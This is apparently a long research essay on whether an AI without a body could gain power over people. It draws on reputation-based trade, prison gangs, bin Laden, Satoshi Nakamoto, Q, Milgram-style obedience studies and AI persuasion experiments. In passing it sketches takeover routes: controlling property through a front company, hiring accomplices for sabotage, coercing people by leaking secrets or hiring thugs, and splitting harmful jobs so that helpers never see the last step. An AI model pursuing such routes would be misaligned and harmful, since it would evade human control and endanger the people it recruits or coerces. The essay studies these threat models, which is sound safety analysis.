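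The condition fails for someone who plans to disappear after the current deal. His weight on the future is zero, so he takes 5 instead of 3. It also fails for someone who can come back under a new name and find that strangers trust him at once, because he can earn 5 in every round. Strangers can protect themselves by making newcomers wait. Suppose a newcomer earns only *P* for some number of rounds before anyone trusts him:

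| Rounds of distrust for a new name | Smallest weight that keeps a trader honest |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No weight below 1 is enough |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

The diamond club required applicants to have two years' experience in the trade and displayed their pictures for ten days so that members could object. New members then paid $5,000 and spent two years on probation.

The condition could fail for an AI. It can open accounts under many names, it has no face to put on a club's wall, and nobody can jail it. If it expects its operators to shut it down next week, or needs its partners only until it has seized power, it has little reason to protect its reputation with them. But an AI with long-term plans might value the future more than a human trader with debts does. Copies of a well-known model might also share a reputation, so that all of them would lose business if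 one committed fraud. Even an anonymous AI could leave a deposit with someone both sides trust. Cheating gains 2 in the current round of the example, so the risk of losing a deposit larger than that would deter even a party that was about to vanish.

People could also cheat the AI. A freelancer who takes an advance and does nothing has little to fear, because the AI cannot sue without revealing that it is an AI. The AI could pay on delivery or hire through a website that publishes ratings, but these precautions work best for small jobs whose results it can check remotely.

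### Force that nobody mentions

All four of these groups had a backstop. Macaulay observed that legal rights can influence a negotiation even when nobody mentions them, because claiming a right is different from begging for a favour. New York's courts upheld the diamond dealers' agreement to arbitrate, and the law against theft protected the stones on the table. Shasta County's ranchers cared little about trespass law, but they took for granted who owned which field. The studies show that people can keep most everyday promises without resorting to force, but not that property would be secure if nobody could call the police.

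Hobbes overstated how much promises depend on force. A promise can be quite strong without it when the people involved expect to deal with each other again. Force also depends on cooperation, because bailiffs and guards must be willing to act, as Hume noted of the Roman emperor's guards.

Readers of Wentworth's essay *Three Notions of “Power”* had a similar argument about AIs. A commenter called tailcalled, the critic who thought that dominance underlies law, expected a society of AIs to need a monopoly on violence, and considered this much the same as a dominance hierarchy. Wentworth replied that humans in small and medium-sized groups often manage with norms and reputation. He suspected that these work badly in large groups partly because people can keep track of only so many others, a limit that AIs might not share. Even if a monopoly on force were necessary, he argued, a single layer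 of it could protect property and contracts while markets did most of the coordinating. Prices give people the information and incentives they need, whereas people in a large hierarchy have to wait for the attention of the person at the top.

Tailcalled answered that rivals more intent on dominance would overthrow such a government, and that a dominant AI could do everything itself without a market. Wentworth countered that autocracies fall behind market economies in industry, and so eventually in military strength. The evidence from ranchers and diamond dealers supports his view that people can coordinate a great deal without threats. But in his market society, someone still controls the single layer of force and can decide whose property and contracts to protect.

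### Borrowing the state's force

An AI is not a legal person, so someone else would have to own any property it controlled. Suppose a company owns a warehouse and its director does whatever an AI tells him. If squatters move in, the company can get a court order and officers will remove them as they would for any other owner, so the AI can in effect use the state's force to keep control of the warehouse.

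An AI that controls a warehouse through a company could lose the physical force behind that control in two ways. The company's director might stop following instructions and run the warehouse for himself, and the AI could not go to court in its own name to stop him. Or the state might act against the company by freezing its accounts or seizing the building, much as governments froze Russia's reserves. Holding cryptocurrency would not solve this problem, because a private key protects only the coins, not a warehouse bought with them.

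Courts also refuse to enforce agreements to commit crimes. In 1725 an English highwayman, John Everet, sued his partner, Joseph Williams, for a fair share of their takings, in a claim that described the robberies as a business partnership. The court dismissed the claim and fined his solicitors. An AI working through a company could sue a landlord who broke a lease on its servers, but not an accomplice who took its money and then refused to sabotage a power station. To hold the accomplice to the deal, it would have to rely on trust, the promise of future business or threats like those that prison gangs make.

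## What can a leader who can only send messages achieve?

Prison gangs enforce deals that no court would uphold, and their leaders direct this from their cells. Yudkowsky and Soares compared a disembodied AI to such crime bosses. Leaders in prison or in hiding are probably the closest human parallel, though an imperfect one, because they have to do almost everything by message. Most of them built their reputations in person before they were jailed or went into hiding.

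### Why street dealers pay men in prison

The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang in southern California, has perhaps 150 to 300 full members. It taxes hundreds of street gangs, often larger than itself, at 10 to 30% of their revenue, according to a summary by the economist Alex Tabarrok reposted in Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011). Skarbek (2011), in *Governance and Prison Gangs*, used federal indictments and other legal documents to explain why the gangs pay. Drug dealers expect to go to jail eventually, and the Mexican Mafia has substantial control over inmates in the county jails, so a dealer who refuses to pay now will be within its reach later. The tax also gives the Mexican Mafia a reason to keep the drug trade running smoothly, so it enforces deals, protects dealers' property and settles their disputes.

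Lessing (2014), in *A Hole at the Center of the State*, found the same reasoning in Brazil. A former drug boss in Rio de Janeiro told him that whatever you do outside, "on the inside you'll have to answer for it." Lessing also built a model of how much a gang can charge. In a simplified version, suppose that paying the gang does not change a dealer's income or his chance of arrest, and that the gang cannot touch him outside prison. The most he will pay is then

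*p* × (*r* + *g*),

where *p* is his chance of going to prison, *r* is what the gang's help there is worth to those who pay, and *g* is the harm it does there to those who don't. The figures in this table are made up:

| Situation | Chance of prison | Help for payers | Harm to non-payers | Most he will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street dealer | 40% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| The dealer during a police crackdown | 60% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
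| The same crackdown, but guards control the prison | 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A shopkeeper who breaks no laws | 0% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

The second row illustrates Lessing's main finding, that mass arrests can strengthen a prison gang. An FBI agent spent ten years on an investigation that ended in life sentences for three leaders of a Texas prison gang, and concluded, "I think I've made them stronger." Arrests can instead weaken the gang if the police concentrate on dealers who obey it, because obeying then makes a dealer more likely to go to prison.

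In El Salvador, jailed gang leaders agreed to a truce in March 2012, and the national homicide rate immediately fell by 60%, so their orders were clearly reaching members outside. In return, the leaders got less strict prisons and mobile phones. Ten years later, President Nayib Bukele's government arrested tens of thousands of suspected gang members and cut off nearly all their contact with the outside world. The gangs lost control of the streets, but the arrests had also removed most of the people who would have carried out the leaders' orders.

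Many of these leaders will never leave prison, yet they still get their way by message. Dealers take the messages seriously because they expect to end up in prison themselves, where other gang members can hurt them. An AI could not rely on that threat, so it would need another way to hurt people, such as publishing their secrets or hiring a thug. It would also do best with victims who are criminals, since they cannot easily report a threat to the police. The Mexican Mafia did not set up its tax by message alone. In 1993 its leaders called southern California's street gangs to mass meetings to announce it.

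### A drug business with a filing system

Prison staff monitor inmates' messages, but smuggled mobile phones have made it far easier for gangs to share information. In the interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek said that the barrier to sharing information was falling "close to zero". The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Command of the Capital, has probably made the most of this. Prisoners in the Brazilian state of São Paulo founded it in 1993, the year after military police killed 111 inmates at Carandiru prison. By 2018 it had some 29,000 members and cells in every Brazilian state. Its top leaders, most of whom were in the same prison, had the final say over its business inside and outside.

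*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) analyses about 150 computer files and 66 pages of a handwritten notebook that police seized in 2012, when they arrested a bookkeeper and a disciplinary officer of the PCC. The documents cover the gang's drug trade in most of São Paulo state outside the capital region. Lessing and Denyer Willis chose them from more than 500 files that a state official had copied for Denyer Willis. The full set included duplicates and dozens of music files apparently meant to mislead investigators.

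The PCC sold drugs on consignment, so dealers paid only after selling them. In five months it supplied about 500 dealers in 89 towns with 550 kg of crack and 90 kg of powder cocaine. It bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500, so it would break even if 23.5% of the debt (2,000 ÷ 8,500) went unpaid. Dealers in distant towns had an incentive to keep the money. Lessing and Denyer Willis's estimates of the unpaid share range from 14% to 27%, and most are below the break-even point.

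The PCC appears to have rarely used violence to make dealers pay. Of the 203 punishments in the files, only one, an execution, was violent. A member who fell behind on a debt got a 15-day suspension, and the gang expelled him if he still did not pay. A second suspension lasted 90 days, with 15 more days to find the money. According to another scholar, Rio's older Comando Vermelho killed debtors in public after a repeat offence.

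Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that mild punishments worked because other criminals learned of them and believed the verdicts. The PCC kept a file on each member, listing past offences and sometimes a phone number to call for details, so anyone thinking of doing business with a stranger could look him up. For serious offences, jailed elders held trials by conference call, with witnesses. Because the gang had a reputation for fairness, a suspended member could not credibly claim innocence.

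Lessing and Denyer Willis see this as a deliberate attempt to build what Weber called legal authority. Marcola, who became leader after an internal coup in 2002, replaced personal rule with posts that members took turns holding. The gang also used mild, formal punishments inside prisons, although it could have been as brutal as it liked there. And it looked after its members. In the region the files cover, it spent about $45,500 a month on vans and buses to take families to visit prisoners, more than four times what it spent on phones, couriers and other ordinary business costs.

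The files cover one region over about a year, and the PCC may have recorded other violence elsewhere. Fear may also have contributed more to obedience than the punishments suggest. A dealer who lost his standing could expect to serve his next sentence without the gang's protection, so a 15-day suspension carried some of the threat in Lessing's model. The files don't show how much of the obedience came from this fear and how much from respect for the rules.

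In May 2006 the PCC's leaders used their organisation to attack the state. Inmates rioted in some 90 prisons, which drew police away to remote sites, and members outside then attacked police, transport and banks in the city of São Paulo. The city was at a standstill for four days, until officials met Marcola face to face. According to Lessing, the young men who carried out the attacks were promised only good standing in return, a kind of "prison insurance". An AI able to write the same orders could not have offered them that reward.

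### Bin Laden's couriers

Osama bin Laden was far more famous than any gang leader but had far less control. American commandos killed him at his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011 and reportedly took thousands of items. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012), a report from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, examined the first 17 captured documents that the US government released. It concluded that bin Laden had little control over the regional groups that fought in al-Qaeda's name.

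Bin Laden avoided the telephone and email because American intelligence might have traced him. Instead, according to Collins in *The Abbottabad Documents*, bin Laden saved a letter on a memory card and gave it to a courier, who met the recipient's courier in a tunnel or a covered market, preferably on a cloudy day. Couriers were to meet at most twice a week, so Collins estimates that a reply took at least a week even from the same part of Pakistan. These precautions helped to keep bin Laden alive for almost ten years, but they made him slow to act. An AI in hiding would face a similar trade-off. It could send a message in a fraction of a second, but each message might help investigators find the computers it was running on.

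Faster letters might not have helped bin Laden much, because the regional groups had their own men and money and could disregard him. He or his deputy Atiyya wrote to the branch in Yemen, telling it to stop attacking the Yemeni army and police and concentrate on Americans. The attacks continued, but Lahoud and colleagues cannot tell whether the branch ignored the letter or never got it. The Pakistani Taliban, an allied group, did not tell him before it tried to bomb Times Square in New York in May 2010, and he followed the bomber's trial on the news. That year he tried to limit such independence by asking Atiyya to draft a memorandum that would bind every group to consult al-Qaeda's leaders before acting. In April 2011, shortly before his death, he was still asking why so few letters came from Iraq.

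He also had to judge people by what they wrote. A letter from a man called Yunis impressed him so much that he put Yunis in charge of attacks in the West. In the message appointing Yunis, he also asked Atiyya for a report on Yunis's age, education and character.

Al-Qaeda's name was one of the few things Osama bin Laden could withhold. When the Somali group al-Shabab asked to join, he refused. Nine months after he died, his successor let the group in.

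Nelly Lahoud later drew on far more of the archive than those seventeen documents for her book, *The Bin Laden Papers*. According to a review by Schweitzer (2022), its central claim is that the West overestimated al-Qaeda's power, particularly in the decade after the attacks of September 2001. When asked in CBS News' *Exposing al Qaeda's Secrets* whether bin Laden was calling the shots from hiding in late 2002, Lahoud answered, "Absolutely not." *Paper Trail of Terror*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, objects that bin Laden "held far more sway than Lahoud concedes." Both could be right, since a group may want a famous man's blessing and still ignore his instructions.

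### Two leaders nobody has seen

Gang leaders and bin Laden were known to their followers before they had to rely on messages. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, started with no reputation. Nakamoto posted the design to a mailing list in October 2008, released the software in January 2009, and dealt with other programmers only by email and on forums.

For a while Nakamoto could direct what Bitcoin's users did. In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, though the system was supposed to stop at 21 million. Nakamoto published a corrected program within hours, and enough users installed it to wipe out the false coins in less than a day. Everyone who held bitcoins had a reason to cooperate. Nakamoto had less success when interests differed. In December 2010 he asked WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, not to take donations in bitcoin because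 he feared the attention would destroy the young currency. WikiLeaks began taking them six months later.

Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, had stopped writing before its users began fighting in 2015 over whether to raise a limit he had put on the size of each block of transactions. In August of that year, someone used one of his old email addresses to send a message opposing a plan to raise it. The message had no cryptographic signature, and many readers thought it was fake. The dispute continued until 2017, when some users split off and started a rival currency. Nakamoto had created an industry and a personal fortune without ever appearing in public, but he had no say in how the dispute ended.

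In October 2017, someone signing as "Q" began the QAnon posts on the message board 4chan, claiming to be an official with access to secrets. Q wrote that Donald Trump was fighting a hidden ring of powerful child abusers. In an early post, Q predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on 30 October 2017. She was not, but Q's following grew to include millions of people who believed at least some of the story.

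Q could get followers to do easy things. In June 2020 Q asked them to take an oath as "digital soldiers", and many filmed themselves doing it. Followers also took serious risks, but usually based on their own interpretation of events. In 2018 an armed follower blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured truck and demanded that the government release a report. Others joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Q had not posted for four weeks. Q had helped persuade them that the country's rulers were evil, but did not decide how they would respond.

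Two teams that analysed the writing style of Q's posts concluded in 2022 that one man had probably written the early ones and another, who helped run Q's later message board, had taken over. Both men denied it. If the analysts are right, the followers kept trusting the name after a different person began using it. An AI might take over a pseudonym in the same way and inherit its audience.

### What an AI would have and what it would lack

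| Leader | Prior reputation | Speed of messages | Means of punishment | Means of checking results | Control achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican Mafia leaders | Feared in jail | Slow under monitoring, fast by smuggled phone | Violence in jail | Word from inmates and associates | Regular taxes from hundreds of gangs |
| PCC leaders | Strong in prison | Fast, by phone | Suspension and expulsion, with violence in reserve | Ledgers and files on members | A large drug trade, and the power to shut down a city |
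| Bin Laden in hiding | Worldwide | A week or more for a reply | Withholding al-Qaeda's name | The news and his deputy's letters | Little over regional groups |
| Nakamoto | None | Fast | None | Public code and ledger | Strong over the software at first, none later |
| Q | None, but claimed a secret post | Fast | None | Followers' own posts | Widespread belief, little direction of what people did |

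Five cases are too few to separate the causes, but only the two gangs had lasting control over people who would have preferred to keep their money, and only the gangs could seriously harm those who refused. Speed of communication does not explain the difference, because Nakamoto and Q could reach their followers as quickly as the PCC could.

A disembodied AI would have the fastest channel of all. It could keep better files than the PCC's bookkeepers, write to every dealer personally, and check any work that leaves a digital trace. It could also sign its messages with a private key, a step that would have settled the argument over Nakamoto's supposed email. But a signature proves only that the sender holds the same key as before, and doesn't give anyone a reason to obey.

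The AI would lack a prison, sworn members, and the standing that gang leaders and bin Laden had earned in person. It could copy the PCC's credit and record-keeping more easily than its threats. For example, it could advance money to people who worked for it, record who delivered, and refuse to deal with those who cheated. But being cut off hurts only people who need to stay in favour. A PCC dealer may need the gang's goodwill to get through his next prison sentence, whereas a freelancer who falls out with an anonymous client can look for another. To deter cheating this way, the AI would first have to become as hard to replace as the PCC is to someone facing prison in São Paulo.

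In all five cases, followers also assumed that the messages came from humans. Bitcoin's users and Q's readers have argued for years about who sent them.

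## Do people obey a machine that gives orders?

An AI that gave orders openly would differ from Q and the gang leaders because its followers would know that a machine was directing them. It would also never be in the room with them. Psychologists have studied whether people obey orders from an absent person since the 1960s, but have only more recently tested this with machines.

### When the experimenter leaves the room

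Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram at Yale tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when told to. Participants thought they were helping with research on learning. Each played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. For every mistake, the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the teacher could hear him screaming in the next room. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter sitting nearby told him to go on.

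Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) obeyed to the end, but the rate varied enormously between versions:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: experimenter in the room, learner next door | 25 of 40 |
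| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left. The difference between the recording and telephone versions is small enough to be chance, but both rates are well below the baseline. Haslam and colleagues estimated that the experimenter's distance multiplied the odds of obedience by about 0.32, with the other features of each version held constant. That would cut the rate from the baseline of 62.5% (odds of 25 to 15) to about 35%.

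Textbooks usually say that the experimenter gave orders by telephone in the version with the telephone number. RemNote's *Milgram experiment*, a study guide, gives the obedience rate as 21%, while 1cademy's *Situational Factors Affecting Obedience in Milgram's Variations* gives 23%, which matches 9 of 40. According to Haslam and colleagues, the experimenter explained the study in person before he left, both in this version and in the one with the recording. The participants who continued without him were therefore obeying someone they had just met, and a disembodied AI could not meet them in person first.

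Embarrassment may explain part of the drop. Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming rude or arrogant by quitting in front of the experimenter. In versions where they could stop without a confrontation, an average of 11% continued to the end, compared with 55% where stopping meant confronting the experimenter. Dolinski and Grzyb describe the participant as torn between hurting the learner and hurting the experimenter. They tested 40 people in each of four arrangements and found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. Someone who receives an order by email can ignore it without facing anybody.

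Strangers have got people to do alarming things by telephone. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had researchers ring 22 hospital nurses, pretend to be doctors, and tell them to give a patient a possibly dangerous dose of an unapproved drug. Hospital rules forbade it, but 21 of the nurses were ready to comply. In a 1977 follow-up, the nurses knew the drug well and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. From 1994, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers of American restaurants and shops to strip-search their employees. People reported more than 70 such calls, but nobody knows how many managers hung up.

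These callers were impostors, like the fake executives who deceived Arup's employee, so their success gives us no evidence about whether people would obey a caller who admitted to being an AI.

Obedience in the table was highest, at 37 of 40, when the participant only read out the words and someone else pressed the switch. An AI might raise obedience in the same way by splitting up a harmful job so that most of its helpers never did the last step. But obedience nearly disappeared when other teachers refused or a second experimenter objected. An AI's opponents could publicly contradict its orders, as Hitler's headquarters did with the plotters' orders in 1944.

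There are several reasons to be cautious about Milgram's figures. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites evidence that he refined the procedure until it produced high compliance. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that tape recordings show the experimenter often pressing people harder than the published script allowed. An experimenter who had left the room could not press people in this way, so some of the apparent effect of distance may be due to less nagging.

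### A boss without credentials

Milgram also varied who was in charge. In two versions, the experimenter left and an actor posing as another volunteer took over. When the experimenter had authorised the actor to set the shock levels, 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 4 of 20 when the actor only suggested stronger shocks.

In Haslam and colleagues' statistical model, having a volunteer in charge raised obedience, but they warn that this finding may be unreliable because only 40 people had such a boss, and the experimenter's absence affected all of them too. But the raw obedience rate was slightly lower under a volunteer (38%) than under a researcher (44%). Haslam and colleagues conclude that earlier writers may have overestimated the importance of legitimacy in these experiments.

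That conclusion would be encouraging for an AI with no recognised position, but the volunteer whom 11 of 20 people obeyed had one, which the experimenter had just given him. He was more like an AI that a hospital or company puts in charge of staff than an AI that appoints itself.

The prestige of the setting seems to matter little. When Milgram ran his experiment in a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. But only 20 of 40 obeyed when he repeated the Yale version with different actors, so the move to the office may have made no difference. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (*Doubting the power of prestige*, 2025) ran a shortened version of the experiment inside and outside a university, and presented it as either science or marketing. Neither change had a significant effect on obedience.

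Young (2024), in *Participants go further for ‘hard’ science studies*, reports research in which people were more willing to follow harmful instructions from teams they saw as doing "hard" science. This fits the theory of engaged followership, that Milgram's participants carried on because they identified with the scientific cause rather than because they were ordered to. If the theory is right, an AI would gain more obedience from a cause people believed in than from an official title.

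### Robots in charge

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in the experimenter's place. For ethical reasons, researchers now stop the procedure at the tenth switch, which is marked 150 volts. Twenty people took orders from the robot and another 20 from a professor. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the four who refused did so between the seventh and ninth switches.

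The result shows that people will follow a robot's orders to hurt someone, at least in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that they obey robots as readily as they obey humans. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The shortened procedure also produces very high obedience whoever is in charge, which makes it hard to tell whether one kind of boss has more authority than another. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, again found that 90% of participants in the standard role pressed all ten switches.

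The difference between how often people obey a human and a robot can be larger when the work is boring. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, asked people to change the extensions of computer files. A person or a humanoid robot called Pepper supervised them and urged them on if they paused for more than ten seconds. Obedience was 75% under the human and 63% under the robot. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants changed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 under the robot. A few very slow participants probably raised the robot group's average, since the number of files would otherwise have fallen further.

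Researchers in Canada had found a bigger gap with the same kind of task. They gave participants 10 files to rename, then 50, then 100, and so on up to 5,000, and stopped after 80 minutes. They also compared machines of different shapes:

| Supervisor | Participants who obeyed until the time ran out |
|---|---|
| Human | 86% |
| Computer server with lights and sound | 50% |
| Small humanoid robot | 46% |
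| Disc-shaped robot | 38% |

The groups were too small to rank the machines, but a humanlike body gave no clear advantage over a box. This is weak evidence that an AI could get people to obey without having a body. An experiment in which people performed up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse, also suggests this. An animated character on a screen and a human on a video call were equally effective, with about 45% of participants completing the whole list. But people were more likely to follow a robot's strange instruction, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video.

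People seem to object most when a machine claims power over them. In one experiment, a robot tried to persuade people to change their answers in tests of memory and attention. It had more success when it acted as an equal than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites a finding that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish. If an AI has no means of enforcing its orders, polite requests may work better.

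### Orders from software

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, ran a much larger experiment without a robot. In December 2025 they showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins. Each coin was worth 10 cents, and one disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. This happened after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed the rule lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Breaking the rule hurt nobody and carried no penalty, and the researchers made sure participants understood this.

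The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other half that an American user of the same recruitment website had chosen it. 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's, although the researchers had expected more people to follow the human's. With nearly 500 people in each group, a real difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely.

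Participants remembered who had set the rule. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 on average and to another user at 5.7. Those in the ChatGPT group also tended to disagree that the rule felt as if it came from a real person.

Many people may follow a rule because it is a rule, whoever made it. In similar experiments where the researchers set the rule themselves, about 60% of people typically obeyed. Participants were also more willing to comply if they thought others would comply or would disapprove of those who didn't. An AI's instructions could come to seem normal in an office in the same way, if employees saw their colleagues following them. But participants had agreed to join the study, and university researchers wrote the instructions that contained the rule. Suri and colleagues varied who made the rule, but the same institution presented it in both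 cases.

People become warier when an AI tells them to treat someone else unfairly. In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, a supervisor gave instructions that discriminated against a single parent. The first three asked people to imagine that they were human resources officers who had to cut an employee's pay by up to $5,000. After they had suggested a figure, the supervisor told them to cut it by $4,151, because a single parent would probably miss more days of work. The supervisor was either a person called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet. The researchers measured how far each participant moved from the first figure towards the one in the instruction:

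| Experiment | AI supervisor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24% of the way | 31% |
| Second | 27% | 37% |
| Third | 27% | 42% if described as empathetic and thoughtful, 26% if not |
| Fourth, with a real bonus at stake | 29% | 40% |

In the second experiment, some participants had an AI with a human name, a humanlike voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions. It had no more influence than a mechanical-sounding one. In the third, a human supervisor who seemed to lack empathy and foresight had no more influence than the AI. People may therefore discount a harmful instruction when the machine or person giving it does not seem able to understand the harm.

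The fourth experiment is the most realistic because participants believed their decision would change a real person's bonus, though the bonus was at most a dollar. The AI supervisor had some influence in all four experiments. Such limited influence may be enough when an AI can write to many people and needs only a few to comply, but it would be a serious weakness in a chain of command.

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment in which a robot got 18 of 20 people to press the shock switches. The robot was physically present, the experiment stopped at 150 volts, and participants had only two choices at each step. The pay experiments let people comply partially, which is probably closer to how employees resist an order they dislike.

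### Workers who already have an algorithm for a boss

Many people already take instructions from software at work, which researchers call algorithmic management. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber use software to direct drivers and to penalise them for suspected misconduct, and Amazon has used it to manage warehouse staff. A driver who follows the app's directions to the next passenger is obeying a machine in an obvious sense. But a company wrote the contract, pays the driver, and decides what happens if the driver ignores the app.

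*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) found that research on workers with AI managers conflicts with research on people who only imagine having one. People who imagine it usually dislike the idea and expect to lose motivation. Workers who experience it are often more positive, and some become more productive. Neither kind of evidence is very reliable. People are bad at predicting their own feelings. Workers who hated the software may have quit before anyone interviewed them, and those who stayed may have feared losing their jobs if they complained.

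Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They assigned 504 workers to human or AI management and found no significant difference between the two groups in performance, motivation, commitment or sense of fairness. The website is a real labour market, but its jobs are short and workers can easily leave one for another.

A later experiment suggests that workers may even put up with worse treatment from an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers stayed as motivated and felt as fairly treated. They also reacted less emotionally to the AI's judgments than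 to a human's. Dong and colleagues warn that this could make exploitation easier, because workers' anger normally limits how unfairly a boss can treat them.

Resentment is also one reason people refuse orders, so an AI that provoked less of it might face less resistance of the kind Sharp described. But the Minecraft workers only had to accept lower pay for a short job they had chosen to do. They did not have to harm anyone or break a law, and they could expect the researchers to pay them what the AI awarded.

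*LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (Chen, 2026) is a plan for a trial that, unlike these experiments, sets an AI against a human boss. At a large shrimp farm in China, workers receive an AI system's forecasts and its recommendations about when to harvest each pond. For some ponds, they can also ask a chatbot to explain the advice. Chen planned to record what workers do when the AI recommends one thing and their manager orders another. The trial was due to end on 1 November 2026, and its registration contains no results yet. The plan lists only 12 units for random assignment, so the trial may be able to detect only large effects.

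If the shrimp workers side with the AI, it might be because they trust its forecasts or because its advice gives them an excuse to do what they already wanted. Chen's plan allows for both explanations. Either way, the AI would have weakened a manager's authority without having any of its own, although the farm would still have chosen to give workers access to it.

### An AI that nobody appointed

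In all these experiments, people had put the machine in charge. Researchers introduced the robots and told participants to obey them, and employers installed the management software. Participants also had reason to assume that the researchers would not let them do serious harm, much as Milgram's participants may have trusted Yale. None of the experiments tested whether people would obey an AI that contacted them on its own initiative, without the backing of an employer, university or government.

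The nearest real case is RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post tasks, choose workers and pay them, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The workers know that the client is an AI, and no manager tells them to accept its jobs. MIRI suggested a similar arrangement, in which an AI could hire someone to put a cat in a carrier.

Even here, the AI makes offers rather than giving orders, and people run both the website and many of the agents that use it. Early activity was also modest. Landes (2026) reported in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One agent offered $40 for picking up a package from a post office. Thirty people applied, but nobody had completed the job when Landes wrote.

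## Can an AI win willing followers or a recognised right to rule?

The AI agent offered $40 for a single errand, fetching a package. A ruler can ask much more of people who believe in him, or who think his office entitles him to give orders, because he does not have to bargain over each task. An AI might win such followers by changing what people think. People who already hold power might also give it an office.

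### Debate champions and canvassers

AI models are now very good at changing minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a leading AI model or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

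The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

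| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with the control group | Extra points for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

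In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

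### Eight weeks of hints

Those participants had agreed to hear an argument in exchange for payment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, recruited American voters, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) for eight weeks, but only when the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

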